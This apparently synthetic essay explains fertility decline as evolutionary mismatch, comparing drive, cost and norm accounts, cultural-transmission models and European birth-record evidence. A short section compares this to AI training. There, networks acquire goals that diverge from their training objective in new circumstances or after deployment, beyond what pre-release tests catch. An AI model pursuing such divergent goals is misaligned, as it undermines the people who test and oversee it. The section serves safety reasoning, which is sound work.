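# Cultural transmission and lifetime learning as sources of mismatch behaviour

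## Contraception and the competing explanations of small families

In most rich countries, and in a growing number of poor ones, people deliberately have far fewer children than they could feed and raise. Demographers track this with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through the current birth rates at every age. The rate describes one period rather than any real woman's life, and the United Nations definition in Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2026) also assumes that no woman dies early. *The economics of fertility* (Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues, 2023) charts the rate for eleven industrial countries. The rate was between four and five for most of the nineteenth century, fell quickly from about 1900, recovered for a while in the baby boom after the Second World War, and settled between 1.4 and 2.1 late in the twentieth century.

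Demographers call a population's lasting change from large to small families a fertility transition. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, describes the usual change as a fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three. Most of the world has now undergone this change. The global fertility rate fell from over five in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2023, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), judge that humanity is now probably below replacement, the level at which a population holds its size. The United Nations baseline is still slightly above it, at about 2.23 against a worldwide replacement level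 of about 2.2, according to the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*.

Evolutionary biologists find this odd because natural selection favours inherited traits that leave more descendants, and animals should breed more when resources are plentiful. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* cites many studies in which richer and higher-ranking members of small-scale societies had more children. In market-based societies, this pattern often disappears or reverses.

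Falling child mortality does not fully explain small families. Parents who want three surviving children need fewer births when fewer children die, but in the simple model that Hannusch and Yum (2026) set out in *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice*, births fall only enough to keep the number of surviving children constant. In actual demographic transitions, the number of surviving children also fell substantially.

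Small families also do not seem to lead to more grandchildren. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed 13,672 people born in the university hospital at Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, along with their registered descendants up to 2009. People with few siblings had better school marks, went to university more often and earned more, and much of this advantage carried over to their children and grandchildren. But it did not lead to more descendants. The more children cohort members had, the more grandchildren and great-grandchildren they had. This relationship was nearly linear and did not level off at high numbers of children, and the average member had 1.7 children. A single Swedish cohort is limited evidence about people worldwide, though shorter studies of other European and American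 populations agree with it.

Small families therefore look like mismatch behaviour, which is behaviour that lowers reproductive success because the present environment differs from the one in which the underlying traits evolved. Calling them mismatch behaviour does not identify those traits or what changed around them. One candidate is an innate drive, a motive such as sexual desire or hunger that develops reliably without teaching. Another is lifetime learning, which covers everything an individual acquires after conception through experience, reasoning or other people. The part that comes from other people is cultural transmission, the passing on of beliefs, values and practices by teaching, imitation or other social learning.

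### Innate drives and the broken link to births

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, sorts evolutionary thinking about small families into three approaches, called here the drive, cost and norm accounts. On the drive account, people evolved to desire sex and status rather than a particular number of children. For most of human history those desires were enough to sustain reproduction, because sex led to births and status brought mates and resources. Contraception then let people with the same desires have sex without the births.

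Some data fit this well. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, collected mating and reproductive data from a representative sample of men in an industrial society. The men's status did not correlate with how many children they had, but it accounted for as much as 62% of the variance in their potential fertility, which Pérusse estimated from how often they had sex. Pérusse attributed the gap to contraception and monogamy. This is decent evidence that higher-status men still have more sex, but much weaker evidence about why births fell, since we can't infer why a couple used contraception from how often they had sex.

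The drive account is weak on why people use contraception. A person who wanted only sex would have no reason to use a condom. At least one partner must prefer not to have a child, and sexual desire cannot explain that preference.

The pursuit of status might explain small families. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argued that selection led people to strive for whatever wealth and status their culture recognises, and to trade births off against them, because until recently wealth and status predicted whose children would survive and reproduce. In a modern labour market, where almost every child survives and people can always seek another qualification, the same striving can reduce births without leaving people more descendants. Goodman and colleagues read their Swedish results as consistent with this. But Kaplan's account differs considerably from the original explanation, because it treats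 contraception as a tool for a purpose people already have and requires them to learn what confers status in their own society and what they must give up to get it.

### What a child costs

The cost account, which most economists favour, treats small families as a response to the price and the rewards of raising children. Doepke and colleagues give a compact version. A parent divides time and money between consumption, a number of children n, and schooling for each child. Each child takes up a fixed share φ of the parent's time. The wage is w, the price of schooling is p, and θ stands for the ability a child has without any schooling. The weight the parent puts on children is δ, and the return to schooling is γ. As long as the parent buys some schooling, the best number of children is

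n = [δ / (1 + δ)] × (1 − γ) / (φ − pθ/w)

A parent with a higher wage has fewer children, because pθ/w shrinks and the denominator grows. An hour with a baby costs more in lost pay, while schooling becomes cheaper relative to that hour. If teachers' pay rises in step with everyone else's, however, p/w stays the same and general prosperity has no effect on births. Births across a whole country then fall when the return to schooling rises. If γ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 with everything else fixed, n falls by three-eighths, for example from four children to two and a half.

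Mothers' wages have a separate effect on family size. If the mother does all the child care, and schooling is left out for simplicity, the number of children, n, is proportional to 1 plus the ratio of men's wages to women's. American women's full-time pay rose over about a century from less than half of men's to about 80%. In the formula, a rise from 50% to 80% reduces births by a quarter.

Other costs of raising children rose too. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* lists several: children stopped earning their keep, relatives who might have helped moved away, and the skills that jobs require took longer to acquire. Rising costs can also be part of a mismatch explanation. According to *When parental care hurts*, people evolved a capacity to match parental care to its likely benefit, but now that each additional child is extraordinarily expensive, this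 capacity leads them to have fewer children than would maximise their number of descendants.

### Norms that spread from person to person

On the norm account, people have small families largely because the people they notice and respect have them. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, which people enforce through approval and disapproval. Colleran describes learning shortcuts that evolved because they usually serve people well. One is prestige bias, the tendency to copy respected people, even in habits unrelated to their success. Another is conformist bias, the tendency to adopt the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict.

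Cultural transmission could lower births without anyone campaigning for smaller families. For example, hundreds of pupils may see the life a schoolteacher gained by delaying children to study. A mother of nine may be just as content, but far fewer young people outside her family see how she lives. Migration and schooling may also reduce contact with relatives, who, on one hypothesis, encourage having babies slightly more than friends and colleagues do. Mathematical models can test whether such small biases could outweigh natural selection.

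Norms and costs are hard to separate. Education fits the cost explanation because it is expensive and takes up years in which women might have had children, but it also exposes people to new ideas. A farmer who copies a prosperous neighbour's small family may be following prestige, or may have drawn a sensible conclusion about money. Sometimes the norm itself creates the cost, as in a model Hannusch and Yum describe, where parents judge their child's schooling against that of other people's children. In this model, everybody spends more but nobody gets ahead, and births fall further the more strongly parents compare.

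The difficulty of separating economic reasoning from imitation matters less, though, for the choice between innate drives and acquired goals. A couple who stop at two children because of school fees have found out about the fees, thought about them and formed a plan, all of which is lifetime learning. Evidence for economic reasoning therefore counts against a pure drive account, just as evidence for imitation does, but not against innate motives in general. Parents may have an innate wish to see their children do well, and conclude from what they learn that this requires having few of them.

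### Predictions that separate the accounts

Timing is the most obvious test of these accounts. On the drive account, modern contraceptives cut the link between sex and births, so births should fall only after they arrive. In the series that Doepke and colleagues assembled, most of the eleven countries were already well below four children per woman before the First World War, about half a century before the pill. Colleran counts withdrawal as critical in many declines, but it requires no invention. If couples could always have used it, its existence cannot explain why they began to limit births when they did. On the cost account, the timing should track the economic return to schooling, women's wages and the end of child labour. On the norm account, it should track contact with people who already have small families, so births in a poor region might fall soon after those in a richer neighbour,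 even if its own economy had barely changed.

The pill could still have contributed to later declines in fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries since 1950 and found that the component common to all of them peaked in 1978. The Marginal Revolution post suggests the delayed effect of birth control as a reason. In the same model, today's declines come from trends specific to each country, which a single technology would not easily explain.

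The three explanations also predict different geographic patterns. Under the drive account, early declines should cluster where contraceptives are sold, and birth rates should differ sharply across a border that keeps contraceptives out. Under the cost account, early declines should cluster around schools and jobs for women. If norms explain the declines, birth rates should differ between linguistic, religious and ethnic areas, even where incomes are similar.

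A pure drive account implies that free contraceptives will cut births sharply whatever people think about family size, and that banning birth control will bring births back up for as long as the ban lasts. The cost account implies a smaller effect, limited to couples who already wanted fewer children but could not get or afford contraceptives. The norm account implies that contraceptives may go unused until approval shifts. Romania's sudden ban on abortion in 1967 was something like the reverse of providing free supplies. Claudia Goldin notes in *Downside of Fertility* that births spiked, but the rise did not last. This suggests that people still wanted small families after losing one means of having them, although couples may simply have switched to other methods, legal or not.

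The supply of contraception is an imperfect test for two reasons. First, people use contraception to space births as well as to prevent them, and Colleran notes that users in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than non-users. Second, better contraception can raise births outside marriage before it lowers them. In a model that Hannusch and Yum present, the share of young women who have a child outside marriage equals the chance that contraception fails times the share who have sex. Better contraception lowers the chance of failure, but by making sex safer it raises the share who have sex.

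Groups that know about contraception and reject it are the hardest case for the drive account, because their members presumably feel the same desires as everyone else. The Old Order Anabaptists, who include the Amish, live in the United States among low-fertility neighbours and often have large families. They also adopt some outside economic innovations, so isolation from technology is not the whole explanation. Colleran treats them as a case where norms block reproductive change. The cost account could also explain large families in such a group if children there work on the farm, leave school early and grow up with plenty of relatives on hand, since they would cost less to raise. Separating the effects of norms and costs would require comparing families who face similar costs under different norms.

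### Origin, spread and persistence

Much of the disagreement is about different stages of the same process. Colleran separates the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility, and argues that each may have its own causes.

The norm account explains how small families spread better than it explains how they began. Most models of copying assume that high-status people already have few children, which leaves open why they started having fewer. Two plausible reasons are costs and competition for positions that, unlike parenthood, are open to only a few people, such as chief executive. The difference between origin and spread may also explain some conflicting field results. Studies of populations early in their transition to smaller families have struggled to find social transmission, while similar work at later stages has found strong effects consistent with it.

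Why the decline has persisted is a separate question. If children simply inherited their parents' views on family size, people from large families would eventually outnumber everyone else and the decline would reverse. Something must keep leading the children of large families to have small ones, and it may not be what started the decline. Doepke and colleagues find that the old link between higher income and fewer children has largely disappeared within many rich countries, and that rich countries where more women work now have higher birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report that the recent fall is concentrated in poorer countries and among less educated women, and conclude that none of the usual mechanisms accounts for it. They conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none, with nothing in the economy to push births back up. The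 pill could therefore help sustain a decline that began long before it, but showing that it does would do little to explain how the decline began.

### Why AI researchers use the example

Natural selection and the training of a neural network both keep whatever scores well, without guaranteeing what goals result. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and some researchers worry that a system trained towards one goal will end up with others that diverge from it in new circumstances. Contraception looks like a precedent, though how far the comparison holds is in dispute. The kind of AI failure it resembles depends on which account of small families is right. If contraception changed people's behaviour while their drives stayed the same, the closest parallel is a network with fixed weights that misbehaves once it has options it never had in training. If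 people learned to want small families, the parallel is a change after training, which could be in-context learning or post-deployment learning. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the text it receives, with its weights unchanged. Post-deployment learning is lasting change in an AI system during use, through new weights, stored memories, rewritten instructions or saved tools. Developers can look for the fixed-weights failure before release by offering the new options in a test, but it is much harder to test for a goal the system has not yet acquired.

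## How a norm that lowers fertility can spread: mathematical models

People who hold a small-family norm have fewer children to pass it on to. If everyone learned about family size only from their parents, the norm would become rarer every generation, much as a gene for low fertility would. Any model in which the norm spreads must therefore include learning from people other than parents. The models differ mainly in who these people are and why their influence would reduce births.

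### Who people learn from

Vertical transmission is learning from parents. Oblique transmission is learning from other members of the older generation, such as teachers, and horizontal transmission is learning from peers. Vertical transmission tends to be slow because, as with genetic inheritance, parents can pass things on only to their own children, while a teacher or a popular friend can reach many more learners.

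Colleran points out that a girl may absorb her mother's views on contraception early, but they don't affect her behaviour until she is grown up. By then she has also heard from many people outside her immediate family. If the economy has changed quickly in the meantime, her mother's advice may be out of date, which is a good reason to listen to others.

What a woman copies, and from whom, depends on her learning biases. She might judge a practice on its merits, which modellers call content bias and which is close to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. With prestige bias, she instead copies successful people without judging each practice. Because it is hard to tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success, she copies many of them, including some that are irrelevant or that will reduce the number of children she has.

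Conformist bias is a disproportionate tendency to copy the most common behaviour. Suppose 20% of a village limits births. Someone who copies a random neighbour has a 20% chance of taking up the practice, while a conformist has a lower chance, perhaps 10%. Once 80% of the village limits births, the conformist's chance is above 80%. Conformity therefore hinders the spread of a new norm while it is rare and speeds it up once most people have adopted it. Both biases may be mismatched to societies with mass schooling.

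### A worked example

Suppose 10 out of 100 parents hold the small-family norm and raise two children each, while the other 90 raise four each. If all children start with their parents' norm, 20 of the 380 children start with the small-family norm. Inheritance alone therefore reduces the norm's share from 10% to 5.3% in one generation.

Now let each of these 20 children win over b children from other families. While the norm is rare, inheritance multiplies its share by about a half and persuasion multiplies it by 1 + b. The norm grows if

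(1 + b) / 2 > 1

so b must exceed 1. With b = 0.5, the 5.3% becomes 7.9%, which is still below the original 10%. With b = 2 it becomes 15.8%.

The approximation only works while the norm is rare, so it can show whether the norm starts to spread but not how far it spreads. Repeating the b = 2 calculation gives 26%, 44%, 85% and then an impossible 223%. The approximation becomes unreliable well before that, because holders increasingly talk to people who already agree with them. The reproductive penalty also shrinks as the norm becomes common. When half of all parents hold the norm, a third of children inherit it, so inheritance reduces its share by a third, instead of by half as it does when the norm is rare.

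Winning over more than one person each is difficult, but the number required depends heavily on the gap in family size. If other families had 2.5 children instead of four, b would only need to exceed 0.25. A norm that slightly reduces family size is therefore much easier to spread than one that halves it.

The example also doesn't explain why b is positive. People can persuade each other to have large families as well as small ones, so b is a net figure, and a useful model has to include some reason for it to be above zero.

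### Status and schooling

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson explain how competition for status can spread a norm that lowers fertility. In their model, a person can have influence as a biological parent or as a "cultural parent", someone whose position draws the attention of many learners. In a passage quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, they argue that people who delay marriage and children to invest in education and careers have an advantage in competing for professional jobs. Those who get the jobs have an outsized influence on what others believe, so the beliefs that helped them succeed spread, and family size falls as a side effect. According to Colleran, even small differences in people's tendency to become cultural parents can be enough for selection to favour behaviour that reduces their number of children. This can happen without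 anyone advocating small families, because learners can copy the ambition before they discover how little time it leaves for children.

Ihara and Feldman (2004), in *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size*, added schooling. "Cultural niche construction" means that one cultural trait changes the conditions under which another spreads. In their model, children learn a preference for education from their parents, and can learn a preference about family size from their parents or other adults. The model assumes that as the average level of education rises, children learn their family-size preference more from other adults, and that people with fewer children are more likely to reach influential positions.

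A stripped-down version with the family sizes from the worked example shows why schooling matters so much. Let m be the share of children who learn their family-size norm from adults other than their parents. Let k be how over-represented small-family people are among those adults, so that k = 2 means twice their share of the population. A rare small-family norm grows if

(1 − m) / 2 + mk > 1

k must exceed 3 when a fifth of children learn from other adults, but only about 1.13 when four-fifths do. This agrees with Ihara and Feldman's result that a slight over-representation can drive the change, provided that learning from non-parents depends strongly on education. In this model, schooling helps the norm spread even if teachers never mention family size, because it reduces the share of learning that happens at home, where large families have the advantage.

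### Peers and conformity

Kendal, Ihara and Feldman (2005) replaced teachers with peers and added conformity, in a working paper called *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*. Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023) later published the model under the same title. Each person either accepts the idea of contraception or does not. Couples who both accept it have a fraction f fewer children than couples who both reject it, and mixed couples have f/2 fewer. Children first learn from their parents. Those who have not accepted contraception may then pick up the idea from peers, at a rate that depends on a coefficient h. Conformity, with strength ψ between 0 and 1, slows this down while acceptance is rare. If neither view has an advantage in passing from parent to child, acceptance spreads from a low level when

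(1 − f/2) × [1 + h(1 − ψ)] > 1

This has the same form as the worked example, with h(1 − ψ) in place of b. The penalty is f/2 because a rare accepter almost always has a partner who does not accept contraception.

If f = 0.6, couples who both accept contraception have 40% as many children as couples who both reject it. Without conformity, acceptance then spreads only if h, the influence of peers, exceeds 0.43. With full conformity (ψ = 1), acceptance cannot spread from a low level, however small the reduction in births. Education can strengthen the influence of peers. In a population where everyone prefers a high level of schooling, the model multiplies h by 1 + γ. If h is only 0.2 and there is no conformity, acceptance spreads as long as education more than doubles h.

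If the model also assumes that education lowers death rates, it predicts when births will fall relative to deaths. If acceptance needs education to spread, deaths fall first and births follow once enough people are educated, which is the pattern demographers usually describe. If peer influence is strong enough without education, births and deaths start to fall together.

Two features of the model limit what we can conclude from it. First, people can learn from their peers to accept contraception, but not to give it up. The model therefore assumes that b is positive without explaining why. In real life people do give up contraception, and the review *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* covers that neglected part of the process. Second, some of the plotted runs start from about two accepters per 100,000 people and cover 500 generations, or more than ten thousand years. They are probably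 best read as showing the direction of change, not its speed.

Colleran describes two extensions. Borenstein and colleagues modelled several connected groups with different levels of education, and found that contact between groups let low-fertility preferences spread in a group with too little education for them to have started there. This might explain why later fertility transitions began in poorer places than earlier ones, especially where neighbours shared a language or religion. In Fogarty and colleagues' model, people learn different things at different ages, and norms cannot lower fertility in places where something prevents people from learning from their peers.

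### Less contact with relatives

In *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) explain b without relying on high-status pioneers. They hypothesise that relatives encourage births slightly more than other people do, which they attribute to shared genes. When people spend more of their lives among non-relatives, the messages they receive about having children become less encouraging on average, even if nobody's motives change.

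Their model has two norms, one for large families and one for small. Each adolescent learns from one parent, who stands in for close kin and has weight A, and from one non-parent, who has weight 1 − A. With probability B_P, a parent who holds the small-family norm passes on the large-family norm anyway. With probability B_N, a non-parent who holds the large-family norm passes on the small-family one. If p is the share of people with the large-family norm, then after one round of learning the share is

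p′ = p + A·B_P·(1 − p) − (1 − A)·B_N·p

If large and small families had the same number of surviving children, p would settle at A·B_P / [A·B_P + (1 − A)·B_N]. When the two biases are equal, this is A. So if the weight of kin falls from 90% to 20%, the share of people with the large-family norm eventually falls from 90% to 20% too. Weak biases slow this change but do not make it smaller.

Large families have more children, though, which greatly limits the decline of their norm. If they have twice as many as small families and both biases are 10%, the same loss of contact with kin lowers the share with the large-family norm only from about 99% to about 92%. Newson and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that all the forces are weak, including the difference in births. This assumption seems reasonable for a gradual decline, in which the expected family falls from 4 children to 3.9 and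 then to 3.8, but the formula does not show that weak biases could take a population straight from four children to two.

They also tested the psychological assumption with 379 women, most of them British. Each read a story in which a childless younger woman asks an older woman whether she should have a baby. The older woman was randomly either her mother or a friend. Participants wrote the older woman's reply and then gave their own opinion. When raising the child would be hard, the odds that a participant favoured pregnancy were about a quarter as high in the mother's role as in the friend's. When it would be easy, the odds were about twice as high in the mother's role, though this difference was not statistically significant on its own. The pattern fits a concern for successful reproduction, which sometimes means delaying pregnancy.

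However, the replies themselves did not differ significantly between mothers and friends. This is a problem for the model, which depends on what people tell each other, not on what they privately think. Relatives also do not always favour more births. Colleran notes that the measured effects of kin on fertility vary widely and that relatives often have conflicting interests over who should reproduce.

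### Falling death rates

In most fertility transitions, deaths fall before births do. The usual explanation is that parents need fewer births once more of their children survive. In *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020) found another way that falling mortality can lead to lower fertility, even if parents don't respond to mortality.

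Their simplest model has F fast reproducers and S slow reproducers, in an environment that can support K people:

dF/dt = r_F·F·W − d·F − β·F·S/K

dS/dt = r_S·S·W − d·S + β·F·S/K

Here r_F and r_S are the reproduction rates of fast and slow reproducers, with r_F the larger, and d is the death rate, which is the same for both groups. W = 1 − (F + S)/K is the room left for growth. β is the net rate at which fast reproducers convert to slow reproduction, and it is positive because slow reproducers are assumed to have more social influence.

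Once fast reproducers have filled the environment, births only replace deaths. A small group of slow reproducers then has fewer births than deaths, which causes a loss at the rate d(1 − r_S/r_F), but it gains converts at the rate β(1 − d/r_F). Lower mortality reduces the loss and increases the gain. One simulation uses r_F = 0.08, r_S = 0.064 and β = 0.01. With a death rate (d) of 0.05, the loss is 0.010 and the gain is about 0.004, so slow reproducers die out. With a death rate of 0.005, the loss is 0.001 and the gain is about 0.009, so they replace the fast reproducers. The two types coexist at death rates between about 0.025 and 0.031.

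The result depends on crowding, because if the population could grow without limit, fast reproducers would have the same advantage whatever the death rate. This is a difficulty for the model, since human populations grew enormously during the transition. Wodarz and colleagues address it by letting people found new settlements, each with its own limit, and the result still holds.

In one simulated demographic transition, the death rate was cut to a sixth of its starting value, and the average reproduction rate halved within about two to three generations, or 50 to 100 years. That is close to the historical pace, but the parameters were chosen to achieve it. People converted at a rate 25 times the faster reproduction rate, and fast reproducers bred five times as fast as slow ones. The simulation shows that copying could be quick enough, but it is weak evidence that copying was the cause.

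In another version, family size varies continuously and people copy a weighted average of their neighbours' family sizes, sometimes with errors. Reproduction climbs to its maximum when death rates are high, settles at a steady level when they are intermediate, and keeps falling until the population dies out when they are low. Because nothing in this version stops the decline at replacement level, it fits the recent experience of many rich countries better than a model with a fixed "small" family size does.

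### Whether small families last

A norm that lowers fertility can spread and later disappear. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models how parents and peers influence whether people adopt a new lifestyle that leads to fewer children. By Colleran's account, 80% of people in the model start with a latent preference for low fertility, which they cannot act on until an option becomes available. Low fertility spreads at first, but high fertility eventually returns if children faithfully inherit their parents' preferences.

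The outcome changes if people can hold several preferences and differ from their parents. Some children of large families are then drawn to a new low-fertility lifestyle, even if earlier ones did not appeal to them. Low fertility can last as long as new lifestyles like this keep appearing quickly.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, showed that a constant supply of new lifestyles is not strictly necessary. It is enough that many children of large families don't follow their parents. Count only daughters, so that one per woman keeps a population level. If nobody moves from the low-fertility group to the high-fertility group, the high-fertility group shrinks whenever

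(daughters per woman) × (share who stay in the group) < 1

If women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters stay, each woman leaves an average of 0.96 daughters in the group. In the full example, people also move the other way. Women in the low-fertility group have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group. The whole population still shrinks, by about 1.3% per generation in the long run.

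The evidence suggests that children do not follow their parents' fertility very closely. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of British upper-class families in which the correlations between the fertility of mothers and daughters ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Chance differences in conception and survival would weaken the correlation even if daughters wanted exactly as many children as their mothers did, so these figures understate how far preferences persist. The trend is also unclear. Kolk and colleagues describe the association as growing over time, but *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that it weakened in France. After controls for socioeconomic factors, the link among Frenchwomen born in the 1960s was only half as strong as among those born in the late 1920s.

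High-fertility groups may not stay high-fertility either. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 was falling in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries. If fertility eventually falls below replacement even among the largest families in a population, faithful inheritance cannot make that population grow.

### What the models assume, and how to test them

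*Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women, describes low fertility among influential people as a general assumption of cultural transmission models. The assumption matters because prestige bias would spread large families in a society where the most admired people had eight children. Boyd and Richerson offer competition for professional jobs as a reason for the low fertility, whereas Ihara and Feldman, like Wodarz and colleagues, only assume it. Newson and colleagues do not rely on this assumption, but their model requires relatives and non-relatives to give different advice, and their own experiment did not clearly show that they do.

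The models also tend to treat people as equally able to act on their preferences. Colleran objects that few of them include individual differences in wealth, even though these affect how an innovation spreads. Most of these models would count a woman as not yet having adopted the norm if she wants two children but can't afford contraceptives, or if she wants two but her husband's family decides for her.

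A more serious difficulty is that economic accounts often make the same predictions. If raising children costs more as the financial returns to schooling rise, educated people should limit births first, and births should fall after child deaths do. Denton and colleagues cite a worldwide analysis in which women's average years of schooling had a stronger negative correlation with fertility than income per person, contraceptive use or the strength of family planning programmes. This fits their assumption that education speeds the spread of new ideas, but it fits the economic account equally well, because schooling also raises women's wages.

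Reproducing the general shape of the fertility transition is therefore a weak test, and most of the models pass it. A better test would measure the quantities the models depend on. Denton and colleagues suggest estimating the rates of vertical and horizontal transmission directly, and some researchers have looked for social transmission in villages. In the worked example, this would mean counting the people each small-family couple wins over and subtracting those whom large families win back, among people who face similar costs of raising children. If the net number were close to zero, copying could not have spread small families, even if the equations reproduced the historical curve.

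## What two centuries of birth records show

Birth records show when and where births fell, but not who persuaded whom. In France, births began to fall around the 1760s, according to genealogical research cited in *Cultural Remittances and Modern Fertility* (Melki, Rapoport and colleagues, 2024). That was two centuries before the pill and about a century before births fell in other European countries.

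The cost account does not easily explain why the decline in birth rates started in France. According to *France's baby bust* in Works in Progress, most French people at the time were poor, rural and illiterate, and England was a century or two ahead in wealth, urban growth and literacy. About half of French children died before age five. England industrialised first, but its birth rate did not start to fall sharply until the 1870s.

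French couples limited births mainly by abstinence or by withdrawal, a method known since biblical times. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021) note in *Fertility and Modernity* that the new devices of the period first appear in English sources, although the small families were in France. Condoms made of sheep gut or fish bladder, which the French called "English riding coats", cost too much for general use, and men used them mainly in brothels.

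This is strong evidence against the simplest drive account. Withdrawal was an old method, but many couples may not have known about it, or may have thought it sinful, until other people informed or persuaded them. Spolaore and Wacziarg do not try to separate new information from new attitudes, which probably can't be done with the birth records. But people acquire both within a lifetime, so either would count as lifetime learning.

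Why fertility fell first in France is less certain. The economist Guillaume Blanc argues in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* that the cause was secularisation. He measures secularisation partly by the share of priests in each département who refused in 1791 to accept the revolutionary state's authority over religion. Where more priests refused, fertility was higher a generation later. Fertility was lower where more people had subscribed to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, even after Blanc controlled for literacy, urbanisation and industrial output. These are correlations, and irreligious places may have differed in other ways. The main institutional alternative, the Revolution's equal inheritance rules, came too late to start a decline in the 1760s, though the rules did give parents a reason to have fewer children and so avoid dividing their land among many heirs.

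### The Princeton project

Most of what researchers know about the geography of the decline comes from the Princeton European Fertility Project, which the demographer Ansley Coale led in the 1960s and 1970s. Its main measure is an index of marital fertility, I_g:

I_g = B / Σ (m_j × G_j)

B is the number of births to married women in a year, m_j is the number of married women in age group j, and G_j is the birth rate of Hutterite women of that age. The Hutterites are a North American Anabaptist community who do not limit births. If a region's married women would have 10,000 births a year at Hutterite rates but have 7,200, the index is 0.72, about the European average before the decline.

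The index covers only married women, so it leaves out the effect of late marriage. Europeans had long kept births down by marrying late or not at all. In Coale's view, the new behaviour was for married couples to stop having children after a few.

The project dated each region's transition to the first time its index had fallen by 10%, for example from 0.72 to below 0.65. Among the 771 regions that Spolaore and Wacziarg analyse, the average date is 1899. Forty-six French regions began first, and Las Palmas in the Canary Islands began last, in 1945. Just over half of the regions began their transition between 1890 and 1920, although their economies differed widely. The Princeton researchers concluded that economic development explained little and that a new way of behaving had spread from place to place.

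The dates don't fully justify that conclusion. Birth rates might also have begun to fall at similar times in regions with different economies because of other changes across Europe, such as in child mortality or the value of schooling. Comparisons between neighbours are more informative because neighbours shared most of these changes.

### Neighbours who spoke different languages

In Belgium, the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 villages in French-speaking Wallonia to nearby villages in Dutch-speaking Flanders with similar economic conditions. Fertility fell first in the Walloon village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and on average it began to fall 20 years earlier in the Walloon villages. The two groups lived side by side along the language border but seldom intermarried, and Lesthaeghe found that they did not adopt each other's attitude to fertility either.

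Larger places show similar gaps. In 1880, 59% of people in Liège could read, compared with 61% in Bruges, but fertility began to fall in French-speaking Liège in 1875 and in Dutch-speaking Bruges only in 1905. In Spain, literacy was 43% in Barcelona and 46% in Bilbao, but fertility began to fall in Barcelona in 1865 and in Bilbao in 1925. Catalan is fairly close to French, while Basque is unrelated to it. Even within France, two Breton-speaking départements did not reach the 10% fall until 1905.

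The city comparisons are weaker than the village ones because cities with equal literacy could have different economies. Liège was an early centre of coal and steel, while Bruges was not. The matched villages largely avoid this problem because their economies were similar. If costs alone drove the decline, it's hard to see why it would so consistently start in the same order across these villages.

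Spolaore and Wacziarg extended the comparison to the whole of Europe. They matched each region to the language or dialect that people spoke there in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and measured its distance from Parisian French on a family tree of languages. French sits at the end of ten successive branches. Italian shares four of them, so its distance is six, and an unrelated language has a distance of ten. They then estimated

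transition year = δ × distance + controls + country effect

The country effect limits the comparison to regions of the same country, which removes the influence of national laws. With controls for geography, δ is about 2.2 years per branch, so a region at the maximum distance would start about 22 years after a French-speaking region in the same country. Adding literacy, urbanisation, population density and distance to coalfields raises the estimate to 3.9 years per branch, though only 296 regions have all these data.

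Distance from English, by contrast, had a small and often statistically insignificant effect. Distance to coalfields did not significantly predict when the transition began. Both results count against the idea that small families spread as a by-product of industry.

The effect of language also faded. In 1871–1900, a region one standard deviation linguistically further from French had marital fertility about half a standard deviation higher. By 1931–1960, the difference was about a sixth of a standard deviation. The distant regions caught up, as they would if a temporary barrier had kept people from hearing about or accepting the new behaviour. A lasting trait that favoured small families among speakers of French and related languages should have preserved the gap. But an economic cause that reached distant regions later would also fit the pattern, if the controls missed it.

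Spolaore and Wacziarg do not treat culture and costs as rivals. In their model, a couple chooses its number of children, f, to maximise

b·f − (c/2)·f² − σ·(f_n − f)

Here b is the benefit of each child, c determines how quickly the burden grows with each extra child, and f_n is the number of children the couple would have without birth control. The penalty for each birth avoided is σ, which could be social stigma or the difficulty of birth control. The best number of children is (b + σ)/c, up to f_n.

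Suppose f_n is 8, c is 1 and σ is 5. If b falls from 6 to 3, for example because children no longer work, couples still have eight children. If σ then falls from 5 to 1, they have four. Economic incentives to have fewer children can therefore grow for decades without affecting births, and births can then fall quickly when norms change.

### How the behaviour travelled

Migrants may have carried French habits abroad. The French rarely emigrated, but France took in many foreigners, partly because its low birth rate had left it short of workers. Melki and colleagues combined French censuses with naturalisation records to estimate how many people from each European region were living in France between 1850 and 1930. They followed 445 regions over time. When a region's exposure to France through its migrants rose by one standard deviation, its marital fertility later fell by about 0.17 standard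 deviations.

Emigration could also lower births at home for reasons other than cultural transmission. Husbands who work abroad father fewer children, and the money they send back may change what their families can afford. Melki and colleagues could check this because fertility varied widely within France. In 1881 the Princeton index ranged from 0.27 in Lot-et-Garonne to 0.82 in Finistère. Fertility fell more in regions whose migrants had gone to low-fertility parts of France. Absent husbands would not explain this pattern, but money sent home might, because low-fertility départements may also have paid better wages.

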